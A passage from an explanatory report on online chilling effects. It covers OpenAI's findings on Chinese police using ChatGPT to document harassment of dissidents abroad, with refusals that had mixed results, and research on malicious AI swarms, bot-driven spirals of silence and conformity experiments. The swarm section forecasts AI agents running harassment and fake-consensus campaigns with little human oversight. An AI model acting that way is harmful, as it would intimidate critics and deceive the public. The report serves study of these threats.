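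A study of Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) found less chilling than the theory might suggest. The law was meant to reduce hate speech on social media, but critics feared that it would also discourage lawful speech. Maaß, Wortelker and Rott (2024) compared more than 7 million comments from before and after the law took effect, on ten public Facebook pages run by German parties and news outlets. According to Festic and colleagues, the share of deleted comments rose slightly in the first two months, but there was no further sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments.

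This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on those pages. It is weaker evidence about fear of punishment, because the law put its main obligations on platforms, and a user whose comment disappears may not feel threatened. An American experiment with 540 people supports this distinction. Stoycheff (2023) showed some participants a notice about surveillance and others a notice about content moderation. Both provoked negative feelings, but only the surveillance notice had a chilling effect.

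Hong Kong is a harder case for chilling-effects theory because its 2020 national security law threatens individuals with prison. Mak, Koo and Rojas (2024) surveyed 504 residents in two waves and found no direct chilling effect on what they expressed on Facebook. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but their fear led them to manage their privacy more carefully, which was associated with more political engagement.

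By contrast, *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022) found that Hong Kong Twitter users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from politically sensitive topics around the passage of the law, according to the summary in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025).

Both findings could be right. Someone who makes her account private and keeps arguing with friends disappears from public Twitter data, but she can truthfully report in a survey that she is still politically active. If many people did this, the law reduced public debate more than it reduced political conversation. A survey may also miss people who left Hong Kong or were too frightened to answer questions about politics, and some who did answer may have been careful about what they admitted.

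Telling people about data collection does not always chill them either. In an experiment with 500 Austrian students, most of them women, Stubenvoll and Binder (2024) taught some participants how companies collect data and others how to protect their privacy. Neither lesson had a significant effect on behaviour, and the group taught about data collection reported less chilling over time. The Swiss articles may have worked because they described worried people, while the Austrian lessons explained how a system operates.

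### A questionnaire for chilling effects

Researchers have also tried to measure chilling effects with a standard questionnaire, the Chilling Effect Scale. Respondents rate 12 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover willingness to speak out, a tendency to stay silent, readiness to express views despite possible consequences, and fear of punishment by the government. One reads, "I worry about being punished by the government for my political views".

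A 2025 survey used the scale with 548 people in the UK, where police and prosecutors had recently brought cases over social media posts. People who called themselves very liberal were the most willing to speak out, and those who called themselves non-political were the most inclined to censor themselves. Political orientation explained about 8% of the variation in willingness to speak.

The result for non-political people shows that the scale can confuse lack of interest with self-censorship. Someone with no interest in politics will probably agree that she stays silent about it online, but she has nothing to withhold. Other statements require people to identify the cause of their silence, such as one that blames it on the government's political use of social media. The answers to the scale's statements were consistent with one another, which is useful, but lack of interest in politics could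 also produce consistent answers.

The sample adds to these doubts. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook, X, LinkedIn and Reddit, so people who had left social media out of fear had little chance of taking part. Only about 40 participants were non-political, and only about 50 were very liberal. The researchers also surveyed participants only once, so the results can't show whether prosecutions changed what anyone said.

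The scale's statements cover only punishment by the government, so it would need different statements to measure the effect of AI-driven attacks. Someone who stopped posting because they feared a crowd of anonymous accounts could still score low on it.

### How far the findings apply to harassment

The Wikipedia and Google studies measured private reading, which harassers usually can't see, so they provide little evidence about harassment. They are relevant, though, to people who know that a chatbot company may scan their conversations. The Swiss finding on sharing opinions is much more relevant to harassment, because a harasser needs something to react to.

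There is reason to expect harassment to have a stronger effect per person than mass surveillance, which is silent and affects everybody, so an individual can assume that nobody is interested in her. As Marthews and Tucker (2017) point out in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, people rightly see open surveillance of one person as a stronger sign of interest than mass data collection. Watching individuals used to be expensive, and even East Germany kept files on only a little more than a third of its people. Digital technology made surveillance cheap but impersonal, and AI can now make personal attacks cheap too. A personal attack makes it easier to imagine both the risk (p) and the harm (H) in the rule for deciding whether to speak.

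There are also reasons to expect a weaker effect. A government can imprison people and a company can close their accounts, while an anonymous harasser often has no power beyond the abuse itself. People can also block harassers, but not NSA surveillance. The American and Danish experiments on witnesses to online abuse found little sign that the abuse silences them.

Direct evidence on harassment is thin and mixed. Penney's 2016 article cites Trepte, Dienlin and Reinecke (2014), who found that people adjusted what they posted after coming across harassing or humiliating messages, but did not change how they managed their audiences or the kinds of information they shared.

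In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) found evidence of what he calls secondary chilling effects, in which people hold back after someone else in their social network receives a legal threat. The deterrence model depends on this effect on witnesses. But his respondents were predicting their reactions to hypothetical situations, and people may overestimate how much a friend's legal trouble would change their own habits.

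The Swiss experiment supports one part of the model fairly directly, because its participants became less comfortable after reading news articles, without anything happening to them or anyone they knew. This fits the survey by Stevens and colleagues, in which most people traced their fears of online harm to the media. The same experimental design would work for harassment. Researchers could randomly vary whether an article on a sensitive topic mentions that a local critic received thousands of threats, then invite readers to publish a comment and count how many do.

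Some harassment is also a form of surveillance. If a stranger quotes a critic's old posts back to her, or mentions the street where her parents live, she learns that someone has been watching her in particular, and she can no longer take comfort in being one of millions of people in a database.

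## China's "cyber special operations" against critics abroad

Transnational repression is a state's effort to intimidate or silence critics who live abroad. A government can rarely arrest these critics, but it can question their parents, freeze their bank accounts at home and pay people to abuse them online. The deterrence model ought to work best here, because police can carry out threats against relatives who remain in the home country.

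Many Chinese dissidents depend on X, which Beijing blocks but cannot censor directly. The Strategist, a site run by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, calls X a "fragile refuge" for them, and Chinese propagandists have followed them there. Much of what is publicly known about AI's role in these efforts comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The company had banned a ChatGPT user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had been working on reports about "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against the Communist Party's opponents at home and abroad.

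### What the user asked for

ChatGPT mostly edited status reports that this user pasted in, and those reports revealed the operations. Lyngaas, in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compares the chatbot to a diary. The posts that investigators later traced did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

In mid-October 2025, the user did ask ChatGPT to help plan one campaign, which was meant to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi after she criticised the human rights situation in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six parts, including negative comments, complaints from invented foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies and an effort to turn public anger towards US tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, as Takaichi took office as prime minister, the user asked it to polish a status report. According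 to the report, the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal, with every part of the plan except the one on Inner Mongolia.

Other reports described a much larger effort. One said that 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. Together the teams used thousands of accounts on Chinese networks and more than 300 foreign platforms, and claimed millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones. At different times the user referred to over 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. Nobody knows whether the other teams are as large, so multiplying 300 by the number of Chinese provinces would not give a reliable total. OpenAI says only that there were "at least hundreds" of staff.

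All these figures come from a single account, as CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* points out, and OpenAI, which published them, has an interest in looking vigilant. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a newsletter post about an earlier threat report, complained that news coverage relied on OpenAI alone and let the company pose as "the good guy". The complaint applies here because only OpenAI has the prompts. This case is still better supported than most, since some of the claimed activity left traces that other people can look up.

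### Matching the claims to public traces

| What the user's reports claimed | What OpenAI found in public |
|---|---|
| Operators launched hashtags against Takaichi | One of the hashtags, with memes that fitted the plan, on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October 2025 |
| Operators spread a story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | A Voice of America report on fake obituaries and gravestones in August 2023, and an X account posing as his funeral committee |
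| A website published personal details of more than 20 dissidents | A site with the same odd name in its logo, which OpenAI had tied to a known Chinese campaign in May 2024 |
| Operators spread false sexual claims about Wang Dan and two other dissidents | Posts on several platforms, from about mid-2023, that always named the same three people |
| Fake accounts posed as dissidents on Bluesky | Five accounts imitating the dissident Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024 |
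| False complaints led X to restrict Hui Bo's account | A restriction on the account on 29 November 2025, with no public record of who had complained |

The Takaichi hashtag match is strong evidence that the user had inside knowledge of the campaign, because hardly anyone had used the hashtag when the user reported it. The fake obituary is weaker evidence, since an official who wanted to impress his superiors could have read about it in the news and claimed it for his own unit.

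One X account also connects the campaign against Takaichi with the harassment of dissidents. In November 2025 it posted the hashtag five times. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to Li Ying, an exiled artist who posts as "Teacher Li Is Not Your Teacher". The replies insulted Li and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders and accused them of spying.

Outsiders can't check many of the other claims, because they concern events offline or inside a platform's complaint system. According to the user, operators posing as US immigration officials warned a dissident, apparently in the United States, that his or her public statements had broken the law. If this happened, the disguise was well chosen. Penney lists the authority of whoever makes a threat among the things that make it chilling, and an immigration officer, unlike a Chinese policeman in America, can threaten an exile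 with deportation.

The user also described pressure on critics' relatives. In one case, the user said, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's family, photographed the posters, and circulated the pictures online as if the posters were authentic. OpenAI could not verify this. But the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers in 2023 of using fake accounts to harass and threaten dissidents abroad, so the evidence for the general pattern is not limited to this user's ChatGPT history.

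### False complaints to platforms

Platforms ask users to report posts that break the rules, and they use software to handle many of the reports. An attacker can file false reports to get a platform to restrict a critic. This isn't strictly a chilling effect, because the critic isn't holding back. It can produce one later if a critic who has lost an account avoids anything that might lead to losing the next one.

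False copyright complaints were used against activists before generative AI. Twitter suspended two activists' accounts over such complaints and later reinstated both, according to The Verge Today (2021). Contesting a complaint can still be risky for an activist, because it may reveal who supplied the disputed material.

In Hui Bo's case, the user claimed that operators had posted abuse under his tweets, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. The user also claimed that they had created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. OpenAI's investigators found fakes in the search results and found that X had restricted the real account. They couldn't establish that the complaints were the reason, and X might have restricted the account over his frequent online arguments even without them.

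In *Digital Authoritarianism*, the law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman (2025) describe a similar pattern in politics, in which powerful people or their supporters abuse a critic and then accuse the critic of being the abuser, which brings on more abuse. In the Philippines, accounts that supported President Rodrigo Duterte sent the journalist Maria Ressa rape and death threats, and his administration then accused her of "cyber libel" and brought criminal charges. In the United States, Elon Musk called a Wall Street Journal reporter's work "possibly criminal" after she linked one of his government staff to a racist account, and she then received a wave of abuse. Citron and Waldman compare this to what psychologists call DARVO (deny, attack, reverse victim and offender), which is how domestic abusers often respond when someone tries to hold them to account.

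In most of their examples, the accusation is public and meant to rouse a crowd. The accusation against Hui went to X's moderation system instead. If X reviews only his angry reply, without the abuse that led to it, a moderator may honestly decide that he broke the rules, or a program may flag him for it.

Citron and Waldman are confident that the strategy silences people. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US safety official whom Musk had criticised, deleted her Twitter account, and the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub did not write for months after a fake sex video and a flood of threats. They also cite a British finding that 73% of women in Parliament, compared with 51% of men, had avoided certain issues on social media because of abuse. But these are effects of abuse in general, and Citron and Waldman do not isolate what the false accusation adds. They also picked cases where the harm was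 plain. Ressa kept publishing despite suffering both the abuse and the accusation.

False complaints also work only if the platform acts on them. In Jiménez-Durán's experiment on Twitter, even genuine reports made removal only slightly more likely, which may be why these operators spoke of filing thousands. The user said some complaints included AI-made "screenshots" as evidence, but it is unknown whether these fooled anyone. Chinese activists seem to regard the problem as serious. *Evaluating X*, an assessment by Human Rights in China (HRIC), treats arbitrary suspensions, coordinated attacks and impersonation as issues to raise with the company.

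### Almost no readers

The campaign against Takaichi was an attempt at persuasion that failed to find an audience. By 28 November 2025, none of the videos that OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. Tweets typically had no likes, shares or replies. The most popular meme on Pixiv, a site for artists, had 108 views. According to the user's own report, platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days, so some posts with larger audiences may have disappeared before anyone checked. If so, they had little effect on Japanese politics. Takaichi won a landslide election early in 2026, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says*.

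The wider operations spread little further. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 posts by the unit on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. That threshold is high, and posts below it may still have had readers, but most of the posts that investigators examined by hand had no readers who seemed genuine. With so small an audience, even persuasive text would have changed few minds.

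The numbers for the 50,000 posts are good evidence that the operators persuaded few people in the West, but they don't show whether the operators silenced anyone, because a harasser needs to reach only the target. The user described a campaign against an X account that supports Taiwan, in which more than 50 fake accounts posted hostile comments, sent the owner terrorist images and filed false complaints. Ratings based on how far content spreads, such as the Breakout Scale, would put this campaign at or near their lowest level even if the owner never posted again.

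### Did the critics fall silent?

The user claimed in reports that harassment had made some dissidents lose followers, post less or give up altogether. OpenAI does not endorse these claims but thinks they "should not be taken lightly", given the physical and psychological pressure involved.

Officials' status reports should be read with some suspicion because they are written for superiors. OpenAI's *Operation "Sneer Review"* (2025) found an earlier group of Chinese operators using ChatGPT to draft performance reviews of their own work. It is safer for an official to exaggerate his role in silencing a dissident in Europe than the number of shares a post received, because a superior can check the shares but can't easily check why the dissident has gone quiet.

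On the other hand, the reports recorded failures, including deleted accounts and low share counts. They also quoted an official on a plan to use forged US county court documents to get a critic's account removed, which the operators had not carried through. Someone who was only boasting would have left these out. Most likely, the operators did much of what they described and made generous guesses about the results.

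OpenAI checked three of the named targets and found that the accounts of Li, Hui and the Taiwan supporter were all still active on 30 November 2025, so at least these three had not given up. But a dissident who had deleted an account in despair would have left nothing to check, and the reports may have been about people like that. Targets who kept posting may also have begun to say safer things. A better test would be to count each target's posts by topic before and after the attacks began, but OpenAI has not published such a count.

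### What Teacher Li says

Li Ying has spoken more fully than any other target about what happened to him. He became known in November 2022, when people inside China sent him pictures of protests against the Covid lockdowns and he posted them beyond the censors' reach. *China* (2024), by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, gives a chronology of what followed. On 28 November 2022, anonymous accounts published his home address in Italy and pictures of his passport, and some sent death threats. State security officers visited his parents the same day and kept coming back for a couple of weeks. Officials threatened to stop his parents' pensions if he didn't delete his account. In April 2023 he found his Chinese bank accounts frozen.

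He kept posting, though by March 2024 he had given up his job and moved house four times for his safety, according to Gan and Xiong in *A dissident in Europe is enraging Beijing*. If the aim was to silence him, it failed, but most people would not be willing to give up that much. A less stubborn person would probably have stopped, and reporters would then have had no reason to interview them.

The police had more success with Li's followers. From December 2023, more than 100 followers in China told him that officers had called them in for questioning. Many had never posted anything political, and the officers only wanted to know why they followed him. On 25 February 2024, Li warned his 1.6 million followers that the Ministry of Public Security was going through them "one by one", and advised anyone who was afraid to unfollow him. Within days, about 200,000, or one in eight, had done so.

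That is around 2,000 lost followers for every interrogation he knew of. The true number of interrogations must be higher, since not everyone would have risked writing to him, but the ratio still shows that fear can spread far beyond the people an attacker deals with directly. Li told Gan and Xiong, "It shows that fear is more deeply rooted in our hearts than freedom". Other exiled dissidents lost followers at the same time.

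People who unfollowed Li did not necessarily stop speaking out, though, or even stop reading his posts. Li had told frightened readers that they could bookmark one of his posts or search for his name instead. A lawyer called Lee, whom the police questioned, unfollowed the account in front of the officer and followed it again as soon as he was outside. By November 2024 Li had 1.8 million followers, but that total doesn't show whether the people who left came back or whether readers in safer countries replaced them.

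So the claim that dissidents lost followers is true of at least one target, who lost them because of police interviews and the alarm those interviews spread. Gan and Xiong do not mention AI.

Searching for Li by name did not always work either. When ARTICLE 19 searched X for his Chinese account name in November 2024, it found over 900 imitators but not the real account. Lacking a better explanation, it concluded that X had probably given in to pressure from Beijing. The operations that OpenAI described 15 months later suggest another explanation. If operators flooded X with lookalike accounts and false complaints, as they claimed to have done to Hui, X's automated systems could have hidden the real account without any government request. Neither explanation has been proved, and X could settle the matter by publishing its records.

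### What AI added

*Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which appears to come from Li's team, welcomed the report as confirmation of what dissidents had experienced for years. It said that the Communist Party "has been using AI to carry out cyberattacks and online harassment". The team is well placed to know about the harassment, but the statement claims more about AI's role than the evidence supports.

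Most of the attacks on dissidents that OpenAI could match to public traces took place in 2023 and 2024. The user reported that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, a program that recognises objects in images. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so it could not have been used for the fake obituary of August 2023. Earlier AI tools might have been, but someone could also forge a gravestone photo with ordinary photo-editing software.

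The volume of posts didn't require AI either. If the unit that made 50,000 posts was the whole provincial force of 300, each operator wrote about 170. Operators in a smaller unit would have had to write more each, but OpenAI does not say how long the posting went on, and a few posts a day would soon add up.

The clearest sign of generated content comes from a single Pixiv account, where four of the five cartoons posted against Takaichi were labeled as AI-made. The user's reports also mentioned using AI for translation and for writing posts. CyberScoop describes AI's role across OpenAI's cases as generally "an amplifier to existing operations", which seems right here.

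AI may turn out to matter more for choosing targets. The user's reports referred to using it systematically to monitor and profile people. The Washington Times (2025) reported in October that a suspected Chinese government user had tried to get ChatGPT to identify the funders of an X account critical of China. Another group asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would automatically collect posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The group received general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

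Going through 1.6 million followers "one by one" is a huge job for police officers, but software could do it fairly easily. In the rule for deciding whether to speak, such software would raise p for obscure people. There is no public evidence that Chinese police used AI to identify Li's followers, so for now the concern is about future use.

Refusals by AI companies had mixed results. In the same June 2026 report, OpenAI described a team, probably at a private firm working for provincial governments in China, that asked ChatGPT for short insults to post at Li. ChatGPT refused. But a separate group of users, whom OpenAI could not tie to a particular institution, generated large batches of comments that included harassment of dissidents. The teams in the February report claimed to use open-weight models, which anyone can download, and to run them on their own machines. The developer of a model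 run this way can't see what users ask for or cut off their access.

People carried out all the measures that imposed real penalties. Police questioned followers and visited parents, and somebody with authority over banks froze an account. They had done such things long before language models were useful to them. In December 2018, Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Crackdown on Twitter Amid Calls For Protection of Accounts* reported that police had detained and questioned a Hui Muslim poet over a tweet about religious oppression. A professor whose university had dismissed him for criticising the government told the station that he had abandoned three Twitter accounts, one after another, because of hacking.

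### When repression backfires

Attacks on a critic can draw attention to the critic's cause. Li's following is larger than it was before the police began questioning his readers. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, tested this in Saudi Arabia using more than 300 million tweets from 2010 to 2017. They identified 49 well-known Saudis the government had imprisoned in connection with what they wrote online, and studied the 36 who still had active Twitter accounts.

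The 25 prisoners whom the government had released by the end of the study tweeted less than they had before their arrest, even a year later. Arabic speakers rated their tweets about the regime from −1 (critical) to 1 (supportive). The average rose from −0.7 in the month before arrest to 0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year the tweets became critical again, though less so than before the arrests, and calls for protest almost stopped. One liberal activist who had defended the Arab Spring was soon praising Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's vision and fluency.

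The arrests did not deter the prisoners' followers. People kept replying to the prisoners and sharing their posts about as much as before. In the year after release, the average tweet by a former prisoner was shared 60 times, compared with 13 in the year before arrest. A sample of about 30,000 followers became more critical of the monarchy and its policies, although these changes were not always statistically significant. Google searches for the prisoners' names jumped after the arrests and then fell back.

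Pan and Siegel also found that 14 comparable critics who had not been imprisoned did not tweet less or become less critical. This is the most surprising result, because these people had the most reason to be afraid. Pan and Siegel suggest that prominent Saudi critics already knew they could be imprisoned at any time, so they learned nothing new from another arrest.

The study's gaps mostly lead it to understate fear. The 13 prisoners without active accounts dropped out of the analysis, and some of them may have been the most thoroughly silenced. The 30,000 followers all had to have interacted with a prisoner at least once both before and after the arrest, which excludes anyone too scared to do so again. At least two of the 14 comparable critics were living abroad by the time the article appeared, including one who was the match for three of the women's rights activists. If they had already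 left when their friends went to prison, they were in less danger than the comparison assumes. Still, the total number of replies and shares did not fall even among people who had followed the prisoners before the arrests, which is hard to explain if the arrests frightened them much.

Pan and Siegel expected repression to cause a backlash when it is public, when it targets prominent people, and when it teaches ordinary supporters nothing new about their own danger. They also thought a backlash depended on the government lacking fine control over social media, and named China as an exception. Li's case fits their account well. His audience grew when Beijing targeted him, but when it questioned people just for following him, his readers in China learned something new about their own risk, and 200,000 of them left in a few days.

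Covert harassment gives the public less to react to. If an exile closes her account after months of abuse from strangers, few people will know that a government was behind it, and nobody will campaign on her behalf. Exposing such operations might restore some of the backlash that secrecy prevents, but it might also spread fear. Li published his warning to protect his readers, and it set off the rush to unfollow him.

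## Whether swarms of AI accounts could make people fall silent

The Chinese operations against dissidents abroad needed hundreds of staff. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could soon run such campaigns with very little human supervision, and that many people would speak less as a result. The article is a policy argument and reports no new experiments, so its predictions about silence have to be checked against other evidence.

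### What separates a swarm from a botnet

Older botnets, or networks of automated accounts, mostly repeat a script. Someone writes a slogan, and hundreds of accounts post or like it on a schedule until the platform's software treats it as popular. Platforms catch botnets by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. In their accepted manuscript, Schroeder and colleagues compared botnets to "megaphones" and swarms to "adaptive conversationalists".

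By their definition, a malicious swarm consists of AI agents that keep their identities, have memories, adapt towards a shared aim, vary their tone and content, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. An agent might discuss football in a local group for months before mentioning an election. Since each account has its own style and posting hours, a search for identical behaviour would probably miss the swarm.

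### Two forecasts about silence

The article describes two ways swarms could silence people, one of which is synthetic harassment. Thousands of AI personas could abuse a politician, academic or journalist, along with people close to them, and adjust the abuse to the target's reactions. Schroeder and colleagues worry mostly that the target may leave public life before anyone establishes that the abuse came from machines and removes the accounts.

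Swarms could also cause a general withdrawal from public discussion online without attacking anyone. Once people realise that machines may have written much of what they read online, they may trust platforms and each other less, and some may stop posting or move to private groups. Attackers could also discredit real people by calling them bots. Some operators might even welcome exposure, since news of a swarm spreads distrust too.

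Both are forecasts. The article calls its accounts of harm "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts, and its passages on harassment and withdrawal cite no studies. The manuscript made stronger claims in places, such as that swarms could create an illusion of majority agreement "within days", while the published version gives no timescale. Schroeder and colleagues also describe forces that could limit the damage. Readers may return to accountable news outlets, and platforms have a reason to intervene because they lose money if users leave, though perhaps they will do only enough to keep people engaged.

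Suspicion of bots could also make some people bolder, because angry replies may do less harm (H) when they seem to come from machines. But it also lowers the benefit of speaking (B), because there is little point in arguing with machines. The article does not estimate either effect. Researchers could do so by telling some participants that a fifth of the accounts in a discussion are bots, then counting how many people in each group comment.

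### What has happened since

In October 2026, the article's two lead authors published a follow-up on Africa with a new group of researchers. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report "no clear evidence" that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They sort AI-driven campaigns into four levels:

| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
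|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates and varies messages | Run the campaign |
| Coordinated synthetic personas | Maintains many distinct fake identities | Direct most of what the personas do |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaign | Changes messages and targets in response to engagement | Supervise less closely |
| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes the campaign's intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | Little beyond setting the overall aim |

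The cases they describe seem to belong to the first two levels. In Ethiopia, former officials and pro-government accounts have shared AI-generated images, videos and music that promote the country's campaign for access to the Red Sea. In Rwanda, a 2024 report identified a pro-government network on X that used AI. The Chinese operation also relied on people for most of its work. Swarms may still be possible, and a well-made one would be hard to find. But if swarms were already driving large numbers of people out of public debate, some of those people would probably have complained by now.

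Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed campaigns to come first, in which a model drafts messages and real people choose, edit and post them from their established accounts. Exposing fake accounts would do little against these campaigns because the accounts would be genuine. Ethiopia's government already has people who could do this work, including a "media army" and paid influencers.

### How a minority shrinks

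Swarms could also silence people by faking a majority, which Schroeder and colleagues call a "synthetic consensus". AI personas in many communities would express the same view in different words and like each other's posts, until the view seemed to have wide support.

Swarms of AI accounts could set off a spiral of silence, in which people who feel outnumbered go quiet and make their side look smaller still. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published the idea in 1974, arguing that fear of isolation makes people keep checking which opinions those around them approve of. News coverage can speed up the spiral because, as Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Spiral of Silence* notes, the media are more likely to report majority views.

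A side can seem to be winning without having more supporters. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021) point out in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression* that a confident minority can silence a hesitant majority by talking more.

The spiral's first step may be weak online. Cabrera and colleagues cite 2017 research finding that what people see on social media only slightly affects their estimate of general opinion. A slight effect could still matter if each person's silence adds to the pressure on the next person.

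### A simulated debate with bots in it

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, simulated this process to find out how many bots it would take to change the outcome of a debate. They used an agent-based model, in which many simple software "agents" follow fixed rules and the researcher observes what happens to the group. Each of these agents is a few lines of arithmetic, not an AI agent.

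The model had 1,000 agents, each equally likely to be for or against something, and their opinions never changed. They were linked in a network where newcomers tended to connect to agents that already had many connections. This produced a few hubs and many agents with few links, as on real social media.

Cabrera and colleagues, who reused the same rules, set them out in full. In each round, an agent looks at those of its neighbours who are speaking and ignores the silent ones. If s of them support its opinion and o oppose it, the opinion climate is

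δ = (s − o) / (s + o).

The agent adds δ to a running score x, which cannot fall below zero. Its confidence c is then

c = 2 / (1 + e^(−x)) − 1,

which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Each agent also has a fixed willingness to self-censor, w, between 0 and 1. It speaks if c is greater than w. (The formula in Cabrera and colleagues' paper lacks the final −1, but without it c would never fall below 1 and nobody would ever go silent.)

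Ana and Ben are two invented agents who are neighbours and share an opinion. Both start with a score of 0.80, and each has three speaking neighbours on their own side and three on the other. Two bots that never stop speaking then connect to Ana and oppose her.

| | Speaking neighbours for and against | δ | New score x | Confidence c | Willingness to self-censor w | Speaks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
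| Ana before the bots arrive | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Ana, first round with bots | 3 and 5 | −0.25 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.30 | No |
| Ben, second round | 2 and 3 | −0.20 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.35 | No |

Ben has no contact with the bots, but he falls silent because Ana did. His silence leaves her with two visible supporters instead of three, which makes it harder for her to start speaking again.

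Without bots, each side came to dominate the simulated debate about half the time. When bots made up 2–4% of the network, the share of debates won by the side they supported could rise from 50% to 66%, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019). This means 20 to 40 bots among 1,000 participants could change the outcome in roughly one debate out of six. Their effect depended on how densely connected the network was and on their position in it.

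Ross and colleagues also found that the best-connected agent in the network determined the outcome 60–70% of the time, about as often as the bots' side won. If the model is right, an attacker might achieve as much by frightening one prominent person into silence as by running dozens of fake accounts.

### How far to trust the model

The 2–4% figure depends on several generous assumptions. The most important is that the bots already have neighbours who pay attention to them. The Russian accounts of 2016 and the Chinese accounts of 2025 mostly lacked such an audience. Schroeder and colleagues think a swarm could win followers by joining communities and fitting in, but nobody has shown this at scale. An operator could also reach people without having followers by replying to popular posts, since people who read those posts will see the replies.

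The model also starts with opinion split evenly, when a small push has the most effect. Cabrera and colleagues found that this initial split affected the results of their version more than anything else they varied. When a side had less than about 30% support, almost all its members ended up silent even without bots. Bots are therefore most useful to an attacker in close contests.

The model's confidence rule silences people too easily because small disadvantages accumulate. If Ana kept facing three supporters and five opponents, her score would reach zero in four rounds. An agent with the same starting score and a w of only 0.05 would be silent by the third round. In the model, even a bare majority of opponents eventually silences almost anyone, though more slowly than a large majority would. In reality, threats have failed to silence some people, such as Li Ying.

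Bots in Ross and colleagues' simulation gained from a central position in the network. Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, used different rules, under which people can change their views, and found that bots with little direct contact with humans can spread opinions further. The share of bots among real accounts is also hard to measure. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) argues that factual errors and biased results have troubled the field for years, and mentions the public dispute over the number of bots on Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. So nobody can say with much confidence whether a typical political discussion is above or below the 2–4% mark.

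Cabrera and colleagues divided the network into communities and found that a minority opinion was more likely to survive when there were many small communities with few links between them. The move to private groups that Schroeder and colleagues expect might therefore protect some dissenters, though these dissenters would speak to fewer people who disagree with them. A swarm with accounts in every community could reduce this protection.

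### Warnings and role models in an experiment

People are less predictable than simulated agents. In *Conformity and Silence*, Morales and Samahita (2025) ran online experiments with 3,152 Americans in 2021 and 2023 to test how people respond to information about backlash and about others' willingness to speak.

Participants rated how much they agreed that trans women should be allowed to compete in women's sports, and most also said whether they thought people are too sensitive about race. The researchers then asked to post each answer on a public Twitter page with the participant's name. Only 24% were willing. Conservative answers were more common, but people with strongly liberal views were the most willing to publish theirs, at about 40%.

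Some participants had first read a text about "cancel culture" and people who had lost their jobs over something they posted, while others had read one about a university. Willingness to publish was about 2 percentage points lower in the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the 2023 experiment, participants also learned what share of an earlier group had been willing to publish under their own names. The researchers randomly gave them either a high figure (60% or 67%, depending on the topic) or a low one (13% or 7%). All the figures were real and came from earlier participants in different US states. People who saw the high figure were about 5 points more willing to publish than those who saw the low one, a statistically significant difference.

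Warnings may still have an effect. The margin of error around the 2-point fall runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1, so the true effect of a warning could be as large as that of the high figure. The risk was also mild. The Twitter page was obscure and temporary, and the researchers expected the recruitment company to refuse to give them anyone's name, as it did. Most participants did not know this, and only 13% thought publication extremely unlikely, but having your name on an obscure list is much less frightening than being the target of thousands of threats.

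*Can Social Pressure Stifle Free Speech?* (Morales and Samahita, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, compared Twitter users who had received negative replies to tweets about race or gender with users who had received positive ones. It found no significant change in behaviour over the following days. Ordinary disagreement may be too weak to silence people who already tweet about such subjects.

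The experiment supports the broad idea behind the spiral of silence, that people look to others before they speak. It doesn't confirm the rule in Ross and colleagues' model, because the simulated agents respond only to the balance between sides, and participants learned how many others would speak but not which side they were on. Morales and Samahita suggest that when many people speak, others infer that the punishment for speaking is mild. In the 2023 version they also considered that people might stay quiet because others were already speaking for them, but the encouraging effect seems to have been stronger.

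Social pressure also changed what people said. Participants who knew their answers might be published gave slightly more liberal ones, by about 5% of the scale. This fits Penney's view that chilled people often conform instead of going silent.

### What attackers and defenders could learn from it

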